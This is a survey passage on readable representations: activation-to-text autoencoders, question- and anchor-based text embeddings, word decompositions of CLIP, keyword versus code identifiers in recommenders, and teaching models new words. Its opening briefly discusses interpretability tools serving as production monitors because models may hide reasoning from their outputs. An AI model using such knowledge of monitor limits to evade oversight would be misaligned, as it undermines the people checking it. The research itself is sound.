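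Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA text shows what caused a model's mistake. They marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, kept cases in which Qwen3-8B answered incorrectly, and then removed the mark to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge tried to work this out from the NLA text. The judge's performance improved early in the NLA's training, but further training and changes to the NLA's design did not help. This may be because an activation contains little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, in which case no description of it could provide much more.

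Demand for tools that translate activations into text is growing anyway. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may become less effective for catching misbehaviour. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already built on these tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

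## Can a space be built whose axes are sentences?

A natural language autoencoder starts with a vector and searches for words that fit it. The reverse approach is to start with readable sentences, give each one its own axis, and measure how much of an ordinary model's geometry the new space keeps. Each coordinate has a stated meaning that a reader can check against the item being represented.

### Answers as coordinates

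Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced a method of this kind for text, QA-Emb, in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*. Training consists of choosing a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the input mention time?" A language model then answers the same questions about each text, and the answers form the text's vector, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Here is a small case with three questions and four texts:

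| Text | Is it about sport? | Is it about money? | Does it describe play in a match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The striker scored twice in the final. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The goalkeeper saved a late penalty. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The football club will spend £400 million on a stadium. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The central bank raised interest rates. | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The stadium text has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the bank text and 0.5 with the striker text. It shares one "yes" with each, but the striker text also has a "yes" that the stadium text lacks, which lowers their similarity. A reader can trace the whole calculation. However, the striker and goalkeeper texts have identical vectors although they describe different events. Three yes-or-no questions allow only 2³ = 8 different vectors.

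Benara and colleagues designed QA-Emb to predict brain activity in three people who listened to over 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. GPT-4 proposed 674 questions, and a statistical procedure reduced them to 29 by dropping redundant ones. For one listener, predictions from the answers to these 29 questions had an average correlation of 0.122 with the measured activity, slightly better than the 0.118 of an older readable method with 985 features. Across all three listeners, QA-Emb did 7% worse than the best language-model vectors.

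Brain activity gives a fixed target for deciding which questions to keep. A general embedding has no such target and must separate any two texts that someone might want to compare. In a small search test, Benara and colleagues scored 0.45 with 2,000 questions, where 1 would mean that the right document always came first. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, scored 0.77.

### Questions from contrasting clusters

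A language model that has to invent questions about a collection tends to write broad ones, which get the same answer for most texts. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, get more specific questions by contrasting groups of similar texts. Their method, CQG-MBQA, works as follows:

1. An ordinary embedding model turns a large collection of texts into vectors, and an algorithm groups the vectors into clusters.
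2. For each cluster, a language model sees some texts from the cluster, some from neighbouring clusters and some from elsewhere.
3. It writes questions that should get "yes" for every text in the cluster and "no" for all the others.
4. The language model answers each question for a new sample of texts, which gives the question a score.
5. The program keeps the best questions and drops any that are too similar in wording to a better one.

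Suppose one cluster is about whales and dolphins, and the others are about sharks and rays, giraffes and deer, and eagles and hawks. "Does it live in water?" also fits sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" also fits giraffes. "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" fits only the whales and dolphins. The score in step 4 is

quality = share of "yes" inside the cluster − share of "yes" outside it.

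A question that gets "yes" for four of five texts inside the cluster and one of five outside scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Sun and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model at the time, to answer 10,000 questions about 8.8 million passages would cost $244,551. They therefore train a small classifier for each question to predict the answer from the passage's ordinary embedding. This cuts the cost to about $41, and the predictions match the language model's answers 96% of the time.

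The readable space thus depends on the ordinary one for both its questions, which come from the clusters, and its answers, which come from the vectors. In practice, each axis is a classifier applied to an opaque vector and labeled with a question. If the vector doesn't contain the answer, the classifier's output is no better than a guess.

### Fewer questions to read

To explain why two texts are similar, a reader has to look at the questions whose answer is "yes" for both. In the similarity tests of Sun and colleagues, pairs had an average of 449 such questions, compared with 1,467 when the questions were written in the style of QA-Emb.

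Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, reduce this number with a hierarchy. They divide the texts into 40 clusters and split each cluster into five, three times over. Each level gets its own questions, which become more specific further down. A program then rewrites the questions as statements and links each one to the broader one it most probably implies. The embedding can use the specific questions while the reader sees only the broader ones.

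For most pairs of levels, over two thirds of the specific questions implied their broader replacements, according to a language model trained to judge implication. When a question doesn't imply its replacement, the replacement can mislead a reader. In one example about blood pressure, "Is the information presented in a clinical or educational context?" became "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" An algebra lesson would get "yes" for the first question and "no" for the second.

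### Similarity to whole texts

*LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) replaces the questions with example texts, called anchors. Each coordinate is the cosine similarity between the text's ordinary embedding and an anchor's embedding, so it can take any value from −1 to 1. Between 200 and 500 anchors are enough for good results. A program selects varied anchors by repeatedly adding the text farthest from those already chosen.

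The table compares these methods with AnglE, the ordinary embedding model that LDIR uses in the rows below. The similarity score is the rank correlation between the cosine of two sentences' vectors and people's ratings of their similarity, multiplied by 100 and averaged over seven datasets. The search score measures how well a method ranks its top ten results, averaged over six datasets, where 100 is ideal.

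| Method | Axes | Similarity | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 | 24.0 |
| Questions in the style of QA-Emb | 10,654 | 65.2 | 17.2 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.6 | 30.0 |
| Hierarchical questions, level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 16.7 |
| Hierarchical questions, level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 27.3 |
| Hierarchical questions, level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 31.6 |
| LDIR | 200 | 82.0 | 45.6 |
| LDIR | 500 | 82.8 | 46.7 |
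| AnglE (ordinary embedding) | 1,024 | 85.9 | 56.2 |

Readable axes come close to AnglE on similarity but fall much further behind on search. Search often depends on details, such as which drug or court case a document discusses, and a question about the general topic doesn't capture them. The hierarchy itself didn't improve the scores, since Oda and colleagues got 79.3 and 30.9 when they reran CQG-MBQA with 16,419 questions.

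The similarity score also isn't a direct measure of geometric faithfulness, because it compares each space with human ratings instead of with AnglE's vectors.

### Is an anchor readable?

One anchor in *LDIR* is a paper title about a new architecture for "named entity recognition", the task of finding names in text. Another is about an antenna for wireless services. A title about recognising names in languages with complex word forms scores 0.76 on the first anchor and 0.38 on the second, while a title about a different antenna scores 0.39 and 0.69. This pattern is easy to understand, but the individual numbers are harder to interpret. A score of 0.38 here means "unrelated", which a reader wouldn't know from the number alone. The title about names also scores 0.53 on an anchor about predicting students' emotions from their conversations with a tutoring program. This could be because both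 concern language or computing, or because both are academic titles.

The high scores don't show that the anchors are good descriptions. For vectors of length 1, each coordinate is the inner product of the text's vector with an anchor's vector, which is a weighted sum of the original coordinates. With 1,024 anchors whose vectors are linearly independent, solving linear equations would recover AnglE's vector exactly, whatever sentences were used as anchors. Simhi and Markovitch's randomly named columns have the same property. Wang, Shen and Huang also found that with 800 anchors, choosing them at random worked about as well as choosing varied ones.

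Making the anchors easier to read removes most of their advantage. When the researchers set each text's 25 highest coordinates to 1 and the rest to 0, two texts shared only about 14 of 500 anchors, but the similarity score fell from 82.8 to 75.9, below CQG-MBQA's. They also tried measuring similarity separately for grammar, meaning, sentiment and logical implication, which would let a reader see how a text resembles an anchor. On three of the datasets, this version averaged 61.4, compared with 74.4 for CQG-MBQA. Wang, Shen and Huang accept that LDIR is somewhat less interpretable than explicit questions.

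Anchors have one advantage over ordinary coordinates, which is that an anchor-based description of a position stays the same when the space is rotated. The readable part of that description is a comparison, such as "much like this antenna paper", so the reader has to work out what the two texts have in common.

### Pictures as sums of words

The counterpart for images uses words as the axes. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, write CLIP's vector for a picture as a sum of CLIP's vectors for a few words. The dictionary contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of captions, after removing near-duplicates and unsafe content. For a picture vector z, the method finds the weights w that minimise

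‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ × (sum of the weights),

where the columns of C are the word vectors and no weight may be negative. The second term pushes most weights to zero, typically leaving 5 to 20 words. Negative weights would fit slightly better, but nobody knows what minus "tiger" looks like. CLIP also keeps pictures and captions in separate parts of its space, so the method first subtracts the average picture from the pictures and the average word from the words.

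*What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) notes that SpLiCE starts with named concepts, whereas a sparse autoencoder's directions have to be named afterwards. For example, SpLiCE represents pictures of curly-coated retrievers as mixtures of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

The words are useful for checking and changing a model. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman" in a standard image collection, and a manual check found swimwear or bras in at least 70 of 600 pictures. Setting the weights for glasses to zero lowered CLIP's accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, but lowered its accuracy on gender by only one percentage point.

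The words record a vector's position poorly. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues found that the rebuilt vectors kept much of CLIP's ability to classify pictures, but their cosine similarity to the originals was often no better than with a dictionary of random vectors. They suggest that CLIP's vectors also contain "noise" unrelated to meaning, which words should not reproduce. But some information is lost because the dictionary lacks a word for it. Many ImageNet classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy considerably. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) points out that filtering the dictionary for unsafe content removes words for nudity and violence, which CLIP does represent. Using more words per picture also helps, as *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) found for its own decomposition, but it makes the description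 longer.

*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRACE, which trains a network to choose the weights. The method is designed to preserve relations between pictures instead of their exact positions. Its training objective penalises differences between the cosine similarity of two rebuilt vectors and that of the two originals. It also requires each rebuilt vector to be closer to its own original than to any other. CLIP classified 61.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly with the original vectors. Accuracy fell to 48.0% with GRACE's rebuilt vectors and 42.9% with SpLiCE's, though GRACE had the advantage of training on ImageNet pictures.

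GRACE's word weights sometimes matched human judgement better than the original vectors did. For pairs of videos, similarity between the weights had a rank correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings, compared with 0.52 for the original model. The largest improvement was in judging whether two videos had the same location, possibly in part because training used labels for the type of scene. The rebuilt vectors reached only 0.42, so the words were more useful as a description than for reconstructing the original geometry. Some of the words were also wrong, such as "Casio g", from a brand of watch, which was among the strongest words for oscilloscopes.

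### Can readers apply the axes?

A sentence can be grammatical and still be useless as an axis if readers disagree about when it applies. One of CQG-MBQA's questions is "Is the article intended for educational purposes?", and two readers could easily give different answers for a medical abstract. Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, propose a test for this, borrowed from social scientists who classify documents by hand. Two independent annotators who see only the axis's definition apply it to the same texts, and their agreement must reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70:

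κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Correcting for chance agreement matters for questions that rarely get a "yes". If two readers each answer "yes" for 10% of texts and give the same answer for 90%, chance alone would give 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.44. The 96% match between CQG-MBQA's classifiers and the language model would give a kappa of about 0.58 if both answered "yes" 5% of the time.

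The researchers also require that an axis not restate what a classifier is supposed to predict. "Mentions an athlete or sports team" is clear, but it explains little about how a program recognises sports news. A general embedding has no single target, so this condition doesn't apply to it.

Their method has one language model propose features by comparing similar texts with opposite labels. Two other models then apply each feature's definition separately, and the method keeps only features on which they agree with a kappa of at least 0.70. In tests with 194 people, the average kappa between readers was 0.69 for features used to detect sarcasm and 0.68 for those used to detect science and technology news. For a rival method, in which a single model writes and applies the concepts, the figures were 0.27 and 0.45.

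Many of the surviving features are patterns that a program can match exactly, such as the presence of a final score. Agreement on these is easy, which raises the averages. For five features of the news task that required understanding the text, kappa averaged 0.75 between language models but only 0.39 between people. Agreement between models can therefore overstate how clear a definition is to human readers, perhaps because the models learned from similar data.

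Clear axes also reduce accuracy. Across ten classification tasks, Wang, Xu and Yang's features averaged 71% accuracy, the same as the rival method's, while a classifier using a full ordinary embedding reached 78%. The features trailed embeddings most on tasks such as spotting fake reviews, where the evidence lies in tone and context.

### Repeated and missing questions

Even clear questions with correct answers can distort the geometry. Suppose we also ask "Does it involve a team game?" about the four texts at the start. The answers are yes, yes, yes and no, the same as for "Is it about sport?", so the new question adds no information about these texts. Yet the stadium text's cosine similarity with the striker text rises from 0.5 to 0.67, its similarity with the bank text falls from 0.71 to 0.58, and its nearest neighbour changes.

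If m questions always get the same answer, a difference in that answer counts m times in the squared distance, which is the same as stretching one axis by √m. CQG-MBQA removes questions with similar wording, but "Does it mention a stadium?" and "Does it mention a referee?" are worded differently and would still often get the same answer. A program can detect this overlap from the answers and give those questions smaller weights. The reader then needs the weights as well as the questions, as with the size and colour words earlier.

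No choice of weights can separate the striker text from the goalkeeper text, because every question has the same answer for both. Separating them takes a new question, such as "Did the attacking side score?", which someone has to think of. Producing more questions by the same procedure brings diminishing returns. Sun and colleagues found that similarity scores levelled off at about 3,000 questions. In the hierarchy, going from 3,462 questions to 13,914 raised the similarity score by only 0.5 points but the search score by 4.3, so the more specific questions recovered some of the finer distances. The search score was still about 25 points below AnglE's.

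## Do readable terms or geometric codes work better as identifiers?

Question-based spaces describe each item with hundreds or thousands of answers, but some recommender systems need labels with only a few parts because they recommend a product by generating its label. A language model reads the labels of a customer's past purchases, in order, and writes the label of a likely next purchase. A program then looks up that label in the catalogue.

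Shops traditionally give products arbitrary numbers, so a model that has learned who buys book 892 can't apply that knowledge to a similar book numbered 4200. Engineers can put information into the label in two ways. A semantic ID is a short sequence of code numbers computed from the item's embedding, and a term ID is a short list of keywords. Semantic IDs are more established. Google, Kuaishou and Meta use them in systems that rank items, according to the tutorial *IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026).

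### Rounding a vector in steps

The usual way to compute a semantic ID is residual quantization. It needs several codebooks, each of which is a numbered list of vectors learned from the catalogue's embeddings:

1. Find the vector in the first codebook that is nearest to the item's embedding. Its number is the first code.
2. Subtract that vector from the embedding, which leaves a remainder.
3. Find the vector in the second codebook that is nearest to the remainder. Its number is the second code.
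4. Repeat with any further codebooks.

The sum of the chosen vectors approximates the item's position. For example, suppose the first codebook contains (2, 2) and (8, 2), and the second contains (−2, 0) and (2, 0):

| Item | Position | First code | Remainder | Second code | Rebuilt position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre | (4.8, 2) | 1 | (2.8, 0) | 2 | (4, 2) |
| Inner tube | (5.2, 2.3) | 2 | (−2.8, 0.3) | 1 | (6, 2) |
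| Saddle | (0.3, 1.8) | 1 | (−1.7, −0.2) | 1 | (0, 2) |

The tyre and the saddle share their first code, so the program subtracted the same vector from both. The distance between them therefore equals the distance between their remainders, which is at most the sum of the remainders' lengths, about 4.5 here. Remainders generally shrink with each step, so items that share a longer prefix generally lie closer together.

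But close items don't always share a prefix. The tyre and the inner tube are only 0.5 apart, but they lie on either side of the line halfway between the two first vectors, so they have no code in common. Their rebuilt positions are 2 apart, four times the true distance. The tube and the saddle share a second code, although they are the furthest apart of the three. As *HASTE* (2026) explains, a later code has meaning only relative to the codes before it, so a mistake in the first code does the most damage.

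### Distances in a tree

IDs that share prefixes form a tree, in which each code selects a branch. Hou, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness Limits of Autoregressive Semantic ID Generation in Generative Recommendation*, define the distance between two items as 2(m − k), where m is the length of an ID and k is the number of codes the two items share from the start. This distance obeys a stricter rule than the triangle inequality:

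d(a, c) ≤ the larger of d(a, b) and d(b, c).

Suppose cyclists buy helmets and gloves, and gardeners buy gloves and trowels. Gloves should be close to both helmets and trowels, but helmets and trowels should be far apart. The tree can't represent this, because if gloves share a long prefix with each of the other two, helmets and trowels also share a long prefix.

The tree also affects what a model recommends. In TIGER, an early recommender that generates semantic IDs, Hou and colleagues found that the probabilities of two items whose IDs differed only in the last code were almost perfectly correlated across users. This makes it hard to recommend one item to some users and the other to the rest. Adding a token before each ID, which gives the model several trees to choose from, improved a standard ranking score by 3.45% on average. The inequality holds for any labels compared by prefix, so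 keywords in a fixed order have the same limitation.

### How many neighbours survive?

*Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026) measured the loss for eight ways of constructing codes, using products from three Amazon categories. The researchers rebuilt each product's position from its codes and compared its ten nearest neighbours with those in the original space. On average, only 32.2% were the same, ranging from 13.8% to 45.1% depending on the method and category. The tree can't be the only cause of the loss, because this test used rebuilt positions instead of prefixes. The replacements were usually close to the product in the original space too, so the codes kept its general area but not its exact neighbours.

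One reason may be that real embeddings are unevenly spread. *Decoupled Residual Quantization for Robust Semantic IDs in Recommendation* (2026) points out that they can crowd together or lie along curved surfaces. Many code combinations then refer to regions with no products, and groups of similar products have to share the few that remain.

The codes can also depend on irrelevant details. *Understanding Semantic IDs* reordered the title and other fields in product descriptions without changing any words. The embeddings hardly changed (the average cosine similarity between the old and new versions was about 0.99), but 38.4% of products received a different ID.

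Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven recommenders with semantic IDs, and one without, under the same conditions to find the best design in *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* A different system came first on each of three datasets. They then measured how far items kept the same 20 nearest neighbours under their semantic IDs, using Jaccard similarity (the number of neighbours in both the original and new lists, divided by the number in either). The best method scored only 0.164 to 0.174 across four datasets, or about 6 shared neighbours out of 20.

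That method was optimized product quantization, which splits the vector into blocks and gives each block its own code. An item near a boundary in one block can therefore keep its other codes. Residual quantization with k-means clustering kept fewer neighbours but generally preserved the order of the closest ones better. By contrast, *Understanding Semantic IDs* ranked product quantization below k-means in all three categories. Both studies found heavy losses, but they used different data and code designs, so it isn't clear which method preserves neighbourhoods best.

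IDs that preserve more neighbours don't necessarily produce better recommendations. In Chen and colleagues' study, a method called SEATER preserved the fewest neighbours, but its IDs gave the highest ranking score on a dataset of short videos when every method used the same recommender. SEATER builds its codes partly from records of what people watched or bought, so its IDs may reflect users' habits better than they reflect similarity of content. Longer IDs can specify a position more precisely, but the model has more codes to get right. When Chen and colleagues varied the length from 2 to 16 codes, product rankings were best with 3 codes for k-means IDs and 6 for product quantization.

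### Keywords as identifiers

*Unleashing the Native Recommendation Potential* (Zhang, She and colleagues, January 2026) introduced GRLM, a recommender that labels each item with five keywords. A perfume might be labelled "perfume, feminine, oriental, woody, calvin-klein". If a language model labelled each product separately, it might call one phone "Cell-Phone" and another "Mobile-Phone", or give two different iPhones the same label, "iPhone". GRLM therefore shows the language model each product together with its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, and prompts it to use the same terms where the products share a property and distinctive terms where they differ.

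The recommender then learns to write a product's terms from its description and to predict the next product in a customer's history. If it writes a label that matches no product, the program picks the product with the most matching terms, giving earlier terms more weight. About 99% or more of the generated labels belonged to real products.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation*, use four keywords, from general to specific. The first names something the product has in common with fairly distant neighbours, and the last something it has in common with its single nearest neighbour. A language model then repeatedly merges synonyms and spelling variants. If two products still end up with the same label, the recommender chooses the more popular one. Here are some of their products under both kinds of label:

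| Product | Semantic ID | Term ID |
|---|---|---|
| Road bike tyre | 195, 311, 230 | cycling, tire, wire-bead, gum-wall |
| Inner tube | 84, 500, 133 | cycling, tube, 700mm, 35-40 |
| Saddle | 546, 11, 132 | cycling, bicycle-parts, saddles, fixed-gear |
| Sensitive facial cleanser | 289, 375, 121 | skin-care, cleansers, cream-cleansers, soap-free-formulation |
| Soap bark cleansing cream | 779, 406, 23 | cleanser, face, cream, soap-bark |

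The bicycle parts share a keyword but no codes. The codes were also trained on which products people buy together, so they needn't follow the descriptions closely. Keywords can also separate similar products. The two cleansers are from the same brand and have similar descriptions, but their labels share no terms because "cleansers" and "cleanser" count as different words. The merging step may have missed this pair because it handles each of the four positions separately.

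The terms can also be misleading or obscure. Kim and colleagues' label for a daily moisturising cream includes "night-creams", perhaps because its nearest neighbour was a night cream. GRLM's terms for a *Star Wars* robot are "interactive, beverage, responsive, durable, collectible". Few people would guess the product from these terms, even though each is a plain English word.

### Accuracy with each kind of label

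Zhang and colleagues compared GRLM with recommenders that use semantic IDs on Amazon purchase histories. The table gives the share of customers whose actual next purchase was among the top five recommendations. OneRec-Think, like GRLM, is built on a large language model:

| System | Label | Beauty | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER | Codes | 4.05% | 2.15% | 3.37% |
| OneRec-Think | Codes | 5.63% | 2.88% | 5.79% |
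| GRLM, terms written without neighbours | Terms | 5.76% | 3.46% | 6.37% |
| GRLM | Terms | 6.07% | 3.75% | 6.84% |

GRLM's advantage was larger when histories mixed two kinds of product. For phones, with histories that also included other electronics, it scored 9.28% and the best rival scored 4.36%. A word such as "portable" means much the same in both categories, whereas a code has only the meaning the model learns for it during training.

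These systems differ in their training as well as their labels. Kim and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison, in which the same language model, Qwen-3.5-4B, learned only to predict the next product:

| Label | Sports | Toys | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic IDs | 2.97% | 5.49% | 5.22% |
| Kim and colleagues' four keywords | 3.37% | 6.34% | 6.06% |
| AgenticTagger's keywords | 2.99% | 5.40% | 4.92% |

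The four keywords did 13% to 16% better than the codes, or four to nine more correct predictions per thousand customers. But the keywords from *AgenticTagger* (2026), a method in which AI agents agree on a vocabulary before labelling, did no better than the codes overall. So how the keywords are chosen matters about as much as whether the label is made of words.

### Memorized sequences

A language model that receives readable labels might recommend an inner tube based on knowledge that tyres need one, or because many customers in the training data bought a tube straight after a tyre. Kim and colleagues looked for the second pattern, which they call one-hop memorization. For each customer, they listed up to 50 products that most often came directly after one of the customer's purchases in the training data, then counted how many of the model's top five recommendations were on the list.

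With both keywords and codes, the language model relied on such products more than TIGER did. In five of six comparisons, its improvement over TIGER was also larger for customers whose next purchase was on the list. Readable labels therefore did not stop the model from relying on memorized sequences. Model size doesn't seem to explain this, since neither larger language models nor a version of TIGER enlarged about 470 times showed a clear trend.

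Kim and colleagues reduced this reliance by also training the model to list products that people often buy near each other and products with similar descriptions. This raised the share of correct predictions with keywords to 4.06% for sports, 7.80% for toys and 7.26% for beauty. The extra training helped more than replacing codes with keywords did, and it also improved predictions with codes.

### What the model already knows about words

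Words like "cycling" and "tube" appeared many times in the language model's training data before it was trained on any purchases. The codes were new tokens, and Kim and colleagues gave the model only a short additional phase of training to connect them with product titles. Higher accuracy with keywords could therefore come from the model's earlier exposure to the words, even if the keywords record positions less faithfully than the codes do. The recommendation tests can't show whether it does. One way to find out would be to replace each keyword with its own meaningless new token throughout the catalogue. Products would still share the same parts, so any fall in accuracy would show how much the familiar words had contributed.

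Experiments with model size are consistent with text having a head start. *Understanding Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs from a Model-scaling View* (2025) found that recommenders with semantic IDs soon stopped improving as their components grew, while those that used the products' text directly kept improving and eventually performed up to 20% better. GRLM also improved steadily as its language model grew from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

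Precise wording seems to matter less. Zhang and colleagues combined ten product categories, which produced 54,255 terms, and replaced each term with the nearest of 3,000 core terms. The share of customers whose next purchase was in the model's top ten fell only from 6.64% to 6.55%. The model's input also included the titles of earlier purchases, which may have supplied some of the lost detail. Nearby products would be harder to tell apart by the coarser terms alone, but the accuracy score barely reflects this.

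A system can also use words to find candidates and codes to choose among them. In *From Interests to Semantic IDs*, Zhu, Di and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write several likely interests as search queries before generating a semantic ID. On video games, 25.91% of the purchases missing from the ten best codes appeared in the top 50 results for at least one query. The queries returned many more results than the ten codes, but restricting the codes to products the queries had found also made accuracy slightly higher than using the whole catalogue.

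## Can new words name what existing words cannot?

Keywords work well as identifiers partly because language models already know them, but a model may also use concepts for which no keyword exists. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for such concepts. Their argument has four steps:

1. People and models divide up the world differently. A model may have concepts that people lack, and its version of a familiar concept may differ from theirs.
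2. People who want to understand or control a model need a way to refer to its concepts.
3. A familiar word can mislead them, because it suggests the familiar meaning.
4. A new word avoids this problem, and people can still use it in ordinary sentences.

Part of their evidence for the first step is that researchers found new concepts in the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. This shows that people can learn a machine's unfamiliar concepts, but not that they need new words to do so. The third step applies to cases such as the "sentiment neuron", which researchers named after finding that its activity matched the sentiment of a text fairly well. A new name would remind readers that what the neuron tracks probably differs from the human idea of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

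One objection to coining new words is that models will come to share our concepts as they improve. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect systems that surpass people to diverge from our concepts instead, but both views are predictions.

### Would a longer description do?

A more serious objection is that familiar words can describe an unfamiliar concept, as they do in a dictionary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but point out that the description could be long and awkward. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

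This reply supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. If a paragraph fully defines the new word, the word only saves space. For the word to name something that existing words cannot, every description of reasonable length must leave something out. Researchers can test this by giving a model either the word or a description and comparing the results.

### Teaching a model one word

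Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added words to Gemma-3-4B, a small open language model. For a word meaning "short", the method works as follows:

1. Add a token, written ~short, to the model's vocabulary, and copy its starting vector from an unrelated word such as "accurate".
2. Take a set of questions and add "Give me a ~short answer" to each.
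3. Pair each question with a short answer written by a stronger model and with an answer of the usual length.
4. Adjust the new token's vector to favour the short answers, and keep every other number in the model fixed.

The training objective uses the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training:

r(y) = log(P(y | x) / P₀(y | x))

loss = −log σ(β(r(short) − r(usual))) − log σ(β r(short)),

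where x is the question with the new word, P and P₀ are the current and starting probabilities, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The first term favours the short answer over the usual one. It could also improve if both became less probable, so the second term rewards making the short answer more probable than it was at the start.

The word's meaning is therefore a position in the model's space of input words, but the word follows English grammar, so a user can ask for "a ~short answer" or "a not ~short answer". If the prompt doesn't contain the word, the model behaves exactly as before. The model receives only the vector, never the spelling "short", which the researchers chose for their own convenience. A person who saw only the vector would learn as little from it as from a feature number.

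Hewitt and colleagues trained seven words, each on 2,100 examples, and tested them on 100 new questions. They scored each word by how much it closed the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. The word trained on those examples brought Gemma's average to 1.9, closing (42.9 − 1.9) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 98%, of the gap.

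### Asking the model what the word means

The researchers then asked Gemma to describe each word, although its training had included no descriptions of them. They used twelve questions, such as what ~wrong responses are, and started each reply for the model with a phrase such as "~wrong responses are characterized by". Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed the replies into one instruction. To check it, Hewitt and colleagues put the instruction in the prompt in place of the new word and measured the same behaviour, a test they call plug-in evaluation. They also tested single-word synonyms that Gemma had suggested:

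| Intended behaviour | New word | Long description | Most common synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
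| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words on average, but a description can pass this test without being accurate, just as a text can recover a vector without being accurate. The training examples for ~wrong, for instance, contained factual errors and other serious flaws, while the description told the model to reply with a random word or a string of characters. The description scored higher than the training examples because nonsense answers are also wrong.

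The scores may also overstate how much some of the descriptions reflect Gemma's understanding. Gemma's replies often showed the behaviour they were supposed to describe. Its replies about ~like, for instance, were full of "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up on this. Hewitt acknowledges in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that nobody has yet worked out when such self-descriptions succeed.

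Other methods do more than simply ask for a description. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) inserts the model's internal representations of learned vectors into a second prompt designed to draw one out. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) trains a separate translator on pairs of learned vectors and texts.

### Synonyms that work only for models

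In an early experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to the questions cut the average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. It also cut the median for Gemini-2.5-Flash from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they have the intended effect on a model but look odd or unrelated to people.

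An odd request alone doesn't explain the effect, since asking for a "record" answer left the length unchanged. But "lack" is less mysterious in context, because Gemma's reply wrongly described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", then listed "no", "lack" and "absence" as synonyms. A person might also guess that a "lack answer" should leave something out.

Many of the other synonyms seem to reflect the vector's starting point. The words for wrong answers and for frequent use of "like" both started from the vector for "single". Gemma's synonyms included "small" and "tiny" for the wrong-answer word, and "solitary" and "lone" for the "like" word. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". These lists are weak evidence of an alien concept, because training may have changed what the vector does without moving it far from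 the original word.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) supports this explanation. It trained one to three vectors to help a model that reads images and text find objects in specialised pictures, such as aerial photographs. The vectors started as copies of the vector for a blank space. Training improved detection, but the vectors' nearest vocabulary tokens were still close to that starting point. The nearest existing words are therefore a poor guide to what such a vector means.

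Models can also respond to longer expressions that people can't understand. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found unintelligible prompts that had much the same effect as readable ones, even on other models. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found that the last token of a machine-generated prompt was often intelligible and strongly affected the output, while some of the earlier tokens were unnecessary.

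### The word against its definition

The seven words aren't evidence that existing vocabulary is inadequate, because the researchers produced the examples for each word with a plain English instruction, such as "Be as concise as possible." A comparison on five more specific concepts, such as references to islands, didn't provide that evidence either. The new words scored 1.54 to 1.91 out of 2, and written descriptions scored 1.72 to 1.92.

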